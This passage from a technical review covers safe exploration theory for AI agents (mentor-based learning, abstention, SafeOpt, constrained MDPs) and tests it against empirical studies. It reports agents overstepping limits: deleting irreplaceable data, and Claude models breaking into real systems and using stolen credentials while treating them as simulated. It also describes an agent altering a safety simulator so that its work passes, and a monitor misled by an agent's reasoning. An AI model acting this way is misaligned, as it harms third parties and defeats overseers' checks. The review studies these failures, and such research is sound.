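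The protection requires a large L, because each additional bit in the description of E doubles the L needed. Even L = 1,024 covers only events for which K + C is at most 10. At that value, the explicit bound on the agent's shortfall in reward is uninformative until the run is longer than 10²⁰ rounds, because it contains a term of 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3). The agent is also incomputable, so any real system could only approximate it.

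### Prior knowledge, mentor quality and doing better

| Approach | What the agent starts with | States | Computation | What the mentor must do | Can the agent do better than the mentor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | Class of mentor policies, exact distances | Infinite | Possible but expensive | Avoid catastrophe, since the agent copies its errors | Hardly |
| Kosoy | Finite list of hypotheses | Finite | Possible for short lists | Avoid traps and sometimes act optimally | Yes, it approaches the optimum |
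| Maillard and colleagues | Access to roll-outs | Finite | Tested on small grid worlds | No mentor, but roll-outs must be available | Not applicable |
| Cohen and Hutter | Countable sets of world-models and mentor-models | Infinite | Practical only for very simple sets | Avoid catastrophe | Yes |
| Cohen and colleagues | A prior over computable environments | Infinite | Approximated in an experiment | Explore safely | Yes, in the experiment |
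| Ebtekar and Cohen | A prior over all computable environments | Infinite | Impossible to compute exactly | Avoid catastrophe | Yes, within limits |

A prior that covers every computable environment requires the designer to know very little, but makes the calculations impossible. Kosoy's short list of environments makes them feasible, but someone has to write a list that contains the true one. Plaut and colleagues require a reliable measure of which states are similar, but no model of the environment.

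An agent's ability to outperform its mentor is also limited. Kosoy's agent takes only actions that the mentor might take, unless it has discarded the true hypothesis. Cohen and Hutter show that a sufficiently pessimistic version of their agent probably never takes an action that the mentor would never take, provided that such actions are computationally simple to recognize. The agent in the coin example does better only because the mentor already chooses heads half the time. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent can't distinguish good novelty from bad. If a recognizable success requires ability that no mentor has, the agent will avoid it just as it avoids a catastrophe.

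The mentor may also have to act in states that it would never have reached on its own. Someone who has always kept good backups may not know what to do with a system that has none. Ebtekar and Cohen therefore ask how feasible it is for a mentor to remain safe when it inherits the results of other policies' actions. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without the same restrictions, and that a mentor who takes over from the original agent may be unable to stop the successor.

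## Learning without a mentor from a known safe start

Giving every AI system a human supervisor may become impractical as more of them go into use, so Liaw and Plaut study an agent that has nobody to ask. The agent can safely do nothing, and it knows one situation in which acting is beneficial. Other researchers start from a set of safe decisions or a complete safe policy.

### Commit or abstain

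In Liaw and Plaut's model, an agent has an existing policy that works well on familiar inputs but may behave unpredictably on others. In each round, the agent either commits to this policy or abstains. Committing gives a reward that is at most 1 but can be hugely negative, and the agent sees this reward with random noise added. Abstaining gives a reward of 0 and no information.

Each input is a list of n numbers. The origin, a list of all zeros, represents a completely familiar input, and an input's distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is. The reward for committing must be positive at the origin, and the rewards at any two inputs may differ by at most L times the distance between them. For example, if L = 1 and the reward at the origin is 0.5, the reward is positive at any distance below 0.5. At a distance of 100, the reward could still be positive, but it could also be as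 low as −99.5.

The inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution that the agent doesn't know. Regret compares the agent with one that picks the better action in every round, so an agent that always abstains has a regret of at most T.

### Two impossibility results

Many standard algorithms begin by trying every action once. Liaw and Plaut prove that this can lead to infinite expected regret. Suppose the average distance of the inputs from the origin is infinite, which can happen even if most inputs are close, because a few are extremely far away. Let the reward for committing at distance D be 1 − LD. An agent that commits in the first round has a regret of at least LD − 1, since it could have abstained for a reward of 0. Its expected regret is therefore infinite, because the average of D is. Abstaining for the first hundred rounds doesn't help, because the agent learns nothing from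 it, and neither does committing with a probability of only 1%. The agent has to consider how unfamiliar an input is before it commits.

Caution isn't enough if every input is unfamiliar. Suppose all inputs are at distance T from the origin. Either committing always has a reward of 1, or its reward is 1 − LD, which comes to 1 − LT for these inputs. Both possibilities give a reward of 1 at the origin, so knowing about familiar inputs doesn't help to tell them apart. Take L = 1 and a million rounds, and let a fair coin decide which possibility is true:

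- If the agent ever commits, there is a 50% chance that its first commitment costs 999,999.
- If it never commits, there is a 50% chance that it misses a total reward of a million.

Either way, the algorithm's expected regret is at least about half a million, so at least one of the two possibilities gives a regret that large. The same argument gives a regret proportional to T for any long run, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret. But the argument works only if the inputs move further away as T grows, which can't happen if they come from a fixed distribution.

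### The trusted ball

With a fixed distribution, the share of inputs beyond a given distance shrinks to zero as that distance grows. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm relies on this:

1. Before the first round, the agent marks out a ball around the origin with a radius of ln T. It divides the ball into small cubes, called bins, with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)).
2. If an input falls outside the ball, the agent abstains.
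3. If an input falls in a bin, the agent commits, unless it has already ruled that bin out.
4. After each commitment, the agent updates the average reward for that bin. It rules the bin out permanently once the average is further below zero than noise and variation within the bin could explain.

For one-dimensional inputs and a million rounds, the ball extends 13.8 in each direction and contains about 2,760 bins of length 0.01.

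This bin size balances two sources of loss. Let w be the side length of a bin. If the agent loses m on average each time it commits in a bin, it needs of order 1/m² commitments to rule the bin out, for a total loss of order 1/m. If m is smaller than about w, the agent may never rule the bin out, but the total loss from all such bins is at most of order wT. The loss from each of the other bins is at most of order 1/w, and there are of order (ln T)^n/w^n bins, so their total loss is at most of order (ln T)^n/w^(n+1). Ignoring logarithms, the two totals are equal when w = T^(−1/(n+2)).

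The expected regret is at most of order

(L + s²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P,

where s is the size of the noise and P is the probability that an input lies more than ln T from the origin. The second term is the price of abstaining outside the ball, where the agent misses a reward of at most 1 per input. If far-off inputs are as rare as under a normal distribution, this term goes to zero. If the probability of a distance above r falls only like 1/r, the term is nearly proportional to T. The table shows both terms per round, with L + s² and all other constants set to 1.

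| Rounds | Radius of the ball | First term, one dimension | First term, two dimensions | Second term if P = 1/ln T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 13.8 | 1.9 | 83 | 0.07 |
| 10⁹ | 20.7 | 0.43 | 50 | 0.05 |
| 10¹² | 27.6 | 0.08 | 21 | 0.04 |
| 10¹⁵ | 34.5 | 0.01 | 7 | 0.03 |

Always abstaining has a regret of at most 1 per round, so a per-round regret bound above 1 is useless. In two dimensions, the bound falls below 1 only after about 10²⁰ rounds.

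The cautious algorithm did better in simulations than these bounds suggest. Liaw and Plaut compared it with a standard algorithm that explores regardless of how familiar an input is, using one-dimensional inputs and up to 500,000 rounds. The standard algorithm did well if committing was always beneficial or extreme inputs were very rare, but it failed badly when extreme inputs were fairly common and committing on them was harmful. The cautious algorithm did well in every case.

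### Many bounded harms

The agent can test commitments anywhere in the ball because none can lose more than about L ln T, but many of them may still be harmful. Suppose the inputs are one-dimensional, the reward for committing at distance D is 1 − D, and large distances are common enough for some inputs to fall in every bin. Committing is then harmful in about 2,560 of the 2,760 bins. The agent can rule out a bin only after committing there at least once, so it makes at least about 2,560 harmful commitments in a million rounds, and the worst of them lose almost 13 each. If committing in a bin loses 1 on average and the noise is about as large, ruling it out typically takes more than 100 commitments.

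Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that errors in their model are "only irreparable for a fixed T". A loss of a million cancels everything the agent could earn in a million rounds, but only 0.1% of what it could earn in a billion. A longer horizon also gives the algorithm a larger ball and so permits larger losses. Later success could offset any single loss in this model, so no loss is a catastrophe, and the theorem doesn't limit how many catastrophes occur. The theorem suits a controller whose worst errors cost money that the company can earn back, but not one that could close the company by wiping the payroll, however long the horizon. Liaw and Plaut suggest that future models could represent catastrophes as traps that the agent can never leave.

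The agent must also know L and the amount of noise, and it ignores what a commitment in one bin reveals about neighboring bins. Liaw and Plaut suggest that finding that a bin is beneficial could justify extending the trusted region around it. An older method, SafeOpt, expands a safe region in much the same way, but tries an action only after it has evidence that the action is safe.

### Expanding a known safe set

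*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt for problems where the learner chooses what to try. One example is electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where some settings help and others hurt. Each decision has an unknown value that must stay above a safety threshold, and the learner starts with at least one decision known to be safe.

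Suppose our controller chooses how many records to copy per second, and the server must keep at least 10% of its memory free. The operator knows that 100 records per second is safe and that each additional record per second uses at most half a percentage point of memory. At 100 records per second, the controller measures 60% free memory, accurate to within two points, so at least 58% is free. It can therefore safely add 96 records per second, for a total of 196. If it then measures 35% free memory, at least 33% is free, and it can add another 46. The steps get smaller as the controller approaches the limit, and it can find the limit without crossing it.

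In general, SafeOpt classifies a new decision x′ as safe if some decision x in its safe set satisfies

ℓ(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where ℓ(x) is a cautious estimate of the value of x, d is the distance between the two decisions and h is the threshold. The estimates come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a margin of error for every decision, tried or untried. In each round, SafeOpt considers the safe decisions that could be the best or could help to expand the safe set, and it tries the one with the widest margin of error.

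Sui and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, every decision the learner tries is above the threshold. This limits the number of unsafe decisions over the whole run, not their average harm. But the threshold applies to the expected value of each decision. If the noise comes from the instrument, as with the memory readings, this makes no difference. If the outcome itself is random, a decision with a safe average can still turn out badly.

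The learner also finds, after a finite number of rounds, a decision that is nearly optimal among those it can reach. If a range of unsafe decisions separates the starting point from a better decision, the learner will never find that better decision.

SafeOpt can learn without taking risks because it measures how far each safe decision is from the safety limit. A controller that observes only whether a database survived can't use SafeOpt because, as in apple tasting, its feedback doesn't include this distance.

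### Keeping a way back

An agent that moves through an environment can also get stuck. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extend the method to this case. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, visits a new state only if three conditions hold:

- The state is above the safety threshold, judging by nearby measurements.
- The agent can reach it from a state in its safe set.
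- The agent can return from it to the safe set through states that are also above the threshold.

The agent must know in advance where each action leads, and actions must have no random effects. Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never visits an unsafe state and explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. This guarantee, too, limits actual unsafe events.

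Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on elevation data from Mars, where a simulated rover had to avoid steep slopes and a crater that it could enter but not leave. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the area that the rover could safely reach. A version without the third condition soon got stuck, and a version without the first condition attempted a dangerous slope.

Turchetta and colleagues gave the rover much narrower margins of error than the theorem requires. For the 100th measurement and δ = 5%, the formula gives a margin of at least 363 standard deviations, even if the term for the terrain's complexity is only 1, but they used 1.4. They explain that guaranteeing safety over the whole run makes the rover very conservative, because every step beyond the known safe set uses up some of the permitted probability of failure. They therefore aimed for safety in each step separately, which doesn't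 limit the total risk.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) later identified such improvised margins as a possible cause of safety violations in methods like SafeOpt. Most algorithms still use a fixed multiplier for the margin, according to *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025). The correct margin depends on a bound on how irregular the unknown function can be, and this bound is hard to obtain in practice. The 2024 paper therefore proposes LoSBO, which bases safety only on L and a limit on the noise. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) explains that the designer can then tune the statistical model without affecting safety, and that L may come from physical knowledge or detailed simulations.

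Work from 2026 relaxes some of these assumptions but keeps the safe start. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends the safe-return requirement to environments where actions have random effects. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) calculates margins differently, but its safety theorem covers each iteration separately. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (September 2026) still lists an initial safe set as a key assumption and notes that finding an upper bound for L is not trivial in practice. If the designer sets L too low, the controller can take too large a step and cross the safety limit.

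### Starting from a strictly safe policy

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) does not assume that similar decisions have similar effects. The learner acts in a constrained Markov decision process with a finite number of states, where the expected cost of each episode must not exceed a limit. It knows one policy whose expected cost is strictly below that limit, and follows it until its estimates are accurate enough. It then estimates reward optimistically and cost pessimistically, and follows the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within the limit.

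With high probability, this learner has zero constraint violation, and its regret over K episodes grows like √K divided by the slack. Halving the slack therefore doubles the regret bound. "Zero violation" means only that the expected cost of every episode is within the limit, so catastrophes can still occur at a steady rate.

*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) makes the use of slack explicit. At the start of each episode, its algorithm, S-OPS, picks at random between the safe policy and an untested one. It sets the probabilities so that the expected cost would meet the limit even if the untested policy's cost were as high as the evidence so far allows.

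Suppose each episode is a single request, wiping a database has a cost of 1, and the limit on expected cost is 0.01. The known safe policy declines every request, so its cost is 0. In the first episode, S-OPS follows an untested policy with a probability of 1%. If that policy is certain to wipe the database, the expected cost is exactly 0.01, so the constraint is met even though the database is wiped in 1% of runs.

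Liaw and Plaut point out that this calculation requires a limit on the loss from a single step. Their model has no such limit, so even a 1% chance of following an untested policy can have an infinite expected loss.

If a strictly safe policy exists but the learner doesn't know it, some violation is unavoidable, but the total violation can stay bounded no matter how many episodes there are. Liu and colleagues calculate this total by letting very safe episodes offset violations, while Stradi and colleagues allow no offsetting. Both totals measure expected cost above the limit, not actual catastrophes.

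In *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Zuo and Stradi (October 2026) determined how much regret a lack of slack must cause. Let d be the slack of the known policy and ρ the largest slack that any policy could have. Their algorithm first searches for a policy with a slack of at least ρ/2, mixing in the original policy to stay within the limit, and then uses the new policy as its safe option. The regret over T episodes is of order √T/ρ + 1/(dρ), up to logarithmic factors, and they prove that no algorithm that meets the limit in every episode can do better. With d = 0.01, ρ = 0.25 and 100 million episodes, this is about 40,400, ignoring constants, compared with 100 million for the original S-OPS bound, which grows like √T/d².

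A designer can't rule out catastrophes just by tightening the limit. A limit of zero leaves no slack, because the expected number of catastrophes can't be below zero, so the theorems don't apply. Keeping the expected number of wiped databases to 0.01 over a million requests requires a limit of one in 100 million per request. As in apple tasting, a controller this cautious hardly learns. If it can't rule out that an untested policy always wipes the database, there is at least a 99% chance that it never tries that policy and declines all million requests.

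## Whether present AI systems meet the assumptions

Most of the guarantees so far assume an agent that recognizes when it doesn't know enough and then asks or abstains. Developers didn't design today's language models and software agents to meet the assumptions of any such theorem, so only experiments can show whether they behave this way. Most of the theorems also treat catastrophe as a result of ignorance, and there is a recent argument against this.

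### Recognizing a question that has no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions lack necessary details, such as one that asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. Others rest on false premises or have no known answer. A small language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and it judged about 88% of a human-checked sample correctly.

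The models abstained on nearly all of one set of questions with unknown answers, but on almost none of a set of clinical dialogues. Model size made hardly any difference, even between 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without that training. They did worse even on mathematics problems from which the researchers had deleted essential information, and they often invented the missing information.

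These models often expressed doubts in their written reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models fail to abstain even when their internal states reflect that a problem is unsolvable. A KWIK learner can't fail in this way, because it has to abstain whenever its remaining hypotheses disagree. In a language model, recognizing that a question can't be answered is a separate ability from abstaining, and Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training weakens the ability to abstain by rewarding definite answers.

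Their models date from 2024 and early 2025, but some newer ones have the same problem. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested models that plan a robot's actions from a camera image. They wrote 6,069 instructions that the robot should not carry out, such as a request for a rubber duck when there is none in the scene. The best model abstained on 39% of them, and a model built for robots on only 16.5%. Better prompting raised the robot model's rate to 93.6%, which still leaves 64 failures to abstain per 1,000 such instructions. Every instruction calls for abstention, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

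Developers can't list all the rare inputs a system will receive, but they can partly substitute invented ones. *PhantomBench* (2026) finds that a model's responses to invented concepts are a good guide to its responses to rare real ones. Training can also help. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trains a model to answer "I don't know" according to a risk level in the prompt, which represents a reward for abstaining. An operator could raise this level before a dangerous task, but like the penalty for each abstention described earlier, it sets no separate limit on errors.

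A model may also be wrong about what it can do. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) cites earlier research in which leading models misjudged their own competence in more than one in five cases. Kale and Dhami asked two small models to invent tasks they could or couldn't do, and then to judge those tasks again. The models scored only 34% and 39% for consistency. Kale and Dhami then rewarded each model for giving the same judgment in eight separate attempts, which raised the scores to 43% and 48%. This reward is highest when all eight judgments agree, even if all are wrong. But the training also improved both models' results on 1,000 questions from an outside dataset, so they didn't merely become more consistent in their errors.

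### Asking too late

An earlier experiment tested help-seeking directly. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game where the player must reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. In 1,000 test levels, the researchers placed the coin at random, and the agent tended to ignore it and keep running to the right. A second agent, trained on levels with randomly placed coins, acted as the mentor.

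The first agent asked for help whenever it was unsure which action to take. This improved its results, but it asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better. Asking when a detector flagged an unusual observation worked no better than asking at random.

Trinh and colleagues suspect that the agent's internal representation doesn't include the coin, because the agent never needed to notice it during training. If so, a distance test based on that representation would classify a level with a misplaced coin as familiar. The mentor algorithm relies on correct distances, so it can't tolerate this error.

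Asking for help at random works in CoinRun because a level has many steps, and early help at any of several points can put the agent on course. It offers much less protection if a single step is fatal, because an agent that asks at a random 10% of steps has only a 10% chance of asking at that one.

### Stopping before an irreversible step

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project. The agent cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and still passed the task.

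Rahman and colleagues collected 2,518 agent runs, of which 1,851 were tasks in a computer terminal, 565 were software repairs and 102 were analyses of biological data. Most of the agents used models from 2025. To find unsafe actions, they searched for keywords and had a language model judge each candidate in the context of the whole run. The judge flagged 65 actions. It classified all of them as unnecessary for the task and 75% as irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent had not acknowledged any risk. The most common actions were overwriting files, deleting data and destroying databases.

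The runs contain about 75,000 steps, so the rate is roughly one irreversible unsafe action per 1,500 steps. At that rate, an agent would take about 650 such actions in a million steps, though not all would be catastrophes.

The count is also uncertain. Between 3 and 14 of the successful runs included an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which of two language models acted as judge. Rahman and colleagues also report that a search for text patterns alone would miss 77% of the flagged actions, which makes it unclear how the judge detected them.

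The 97% figure doesn't measure how often agents stop before a dangerous step, because an agent that noticed the danger and stopped would not appear among the 65 cases. The study counts neither such stops nor requests for help. The researchers' list of 88 failure types includes guessing at an ambiguous instruction instead of asking, but the judge didn't assign that type to any of the 6,967 mistakes. The tasks may have given agents little reason or opportunity to ask.

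Feedback on the task would not have taught the agents to be more careful. Each step has a separate label for whether it helped or hindered the task, and 54% of the unsafe actions are labelled correct. A learner that received only these labels would treat most of the unsafe actions as examples to follow.

### When an agent misreads its surroundings

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during security tests. The models had been instructed to attack a fictional target and told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. When Anthropic first reported three of the incidents in July, it explained them as operational failures in which the models mistook real targets for part of a simulation. In the September assessment, Anthropic withdrew this explanation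 and attributed the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness.

Claude Mythos 5, for example, uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as simulated. Anthropic reran the model from points in the middle of the incident with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Yet separate copies that saw the original evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognize that the systems were real.

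The model therefore seems to have had enough information to doubt that it was in a simulation. The attack was harmless only if the systems were simulated, so a KWIK learner that considered both possibilities would have had to abstain. The theorems assume that the agent's test for unfamiliar or dangerous situations works equally well whatever the agent is trying to do, but here the task appears to have biased the test.

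Another incident undermines the assumption that an agent can always abstain. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was unable to abort its task and then broke into outside systems.

In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, which is an improvement but still a high rate. These figures don't measure how often such behavior would occur in ordinary use, because the models were told to carry out an attack and the usual safeguards were absent.

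A separate monitor, instead of the agent, can decide when to stop. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably block this kind of behavior. But a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it concluded from that reasoning that the systems were simulated. A mentor who relies on the agent's description of a situation could make the same mistake.

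### Catastrophe through competence

Asking when unsure doesn't help if an agent knows exactly what its actions will do but has the wrong objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an agent that manages the software for an energy grid. Its score depends on the number of power outages and on whether the software passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent raises the danger level at which a shutdown occurs, then alters the simulator so the software still passes. This could lead to a catastrophic blackout, even though the agent correctly predicted the effect on its score at every step.

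In their model, the designer gives the agent a fixed scoring rule that only approximates what the designer wants. The agent then learns everything about its environment and maximizes the score. An untrained agent is useless but harmless. For example, an untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies still. A highly capable agent can cause extreme outcomes, most of which are bad.

Their simplest case shows how much information a safe scoring rule needs. Let s be the share of possible outcomes that are safe, v the required probability of a safe outcome, and p the probability that any particular outcome turns out to be attainable. The scoring rule must then contain at least

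(1/p) × [v log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s))]

bits of information about what the designer wants. If one outcome in a million is safe and v is 99%, the bracket comes to about 20 bits, which is roughly what it takes to pick out one safe outcome in a million. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so the rule needs a safe choice for every case. With p at one in a billion, the total is about 20 billion bits.

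That is only 2.5 gigabytes, but Marklund and colleagues think a real coding agent would require far more. Describing a single outcome, with all its future data and logs, might take terabytes, and the rule might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that knowing the value of one outcome tells you nothing about the value of any other. This makes the problem as hard as finding one hazard among N unrelated inputs. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with the same value, but knowing the value of one group still tells you nothing about any other group. If people's preferences follow broader patterns, a designer could need much less information. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that keeps asking what its designer wants, and it may not apply to deployed models that no longer learn, since these may not be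 maximizing any score.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting how strongly the agent optimizes can make even a poor scoring rule useful, but they don't show how to find the right limit.

Real systems have failed in both ways. The agent that cleared the directory apparently didn't know what it was deleting. Claude Mythos 5, by contrast, needed considerable skill to publish its package and use the stolen credentials.

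### Guarantees that survive a wrong objective

A guarantee that compares an agent with a safe mentor can still hold because it needs no scoring rule. The agent of Plaut and colleagues copies its mentor and never observes a reward. Marklund and colleagues' argument applies only to objectives that score outcomes, and they exclude such imitation. If the other assumptions of Plaut and colleagues' theorem hold, its bound on the chance of catastrophe still applies, even to catastrophes that nobody thought to list.

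Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent maximizes a reward, but its safety bound holds even if the reward is wrong. The bound is useful only for events that a short program can recognize. Such a program can probably recognize that a database is empty, but it may not be able to recognize a gradual weakening of a grid's protections.

Kosoy's agent has less protection. It takes only actions the mentor might take, but chooses among them according to its reward. If the reward is wrong, the agent could combine actions the mentor rarely takes into a sequence the mentor would almost never complete.

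Guarantees of zero errors, such as those for KWIK learning and the closure algorithm, cover only errors that show up in the labels. If "safe" is defined as "passes the simulation", an agent that alters the simulator can endanger the grid without making any false acceptances.

### What would test the theorems

None of these studies measures the quantities in the theorems. The abstention benchmarks measure how often a model abstains on separate questions, while the theorems bound totals over a long run in which the agent learns from the answers. The CoinRun experiment comes closest because it compares an agent with its mentor at different rates of asking, but the agent doesn't learn from the help it gets and missing a coin isn't catastrophic.

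Researchers could measure these quantities in a sealed copy of a company's systems, where they know which operations are dangerous and can restore the data after each run:

- To count catastrophes and queries, they could give the agent a long series of requests and a mentor to ask. They would count the dangerous operations it runs separately from its questions, then repeat the test with much longer runs to see whether either total levels off.
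- To measure regret, they could have the mentor handle separate runs from the same starting point and compare the two chances of catastrophe.
- To test local generalization, they could find pairs of requests that the agent's distance measure treats as close, and apply the mentor's action for one to the other. The added risk divided by the distance gives a minimum value for L.
- To test the argument about competence, they could train the agent harder on the same objective and see whether it causes more harm.

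The agent might behave differently if it recognized the copy as a simulation, so Anthropic interprets its own replications cautiously. Such tests also can't certify a very low risk, but they can disprove an assumption. For example, a single pair of close requests with a large enough difference in risk would show that the chosen value of L is too low.
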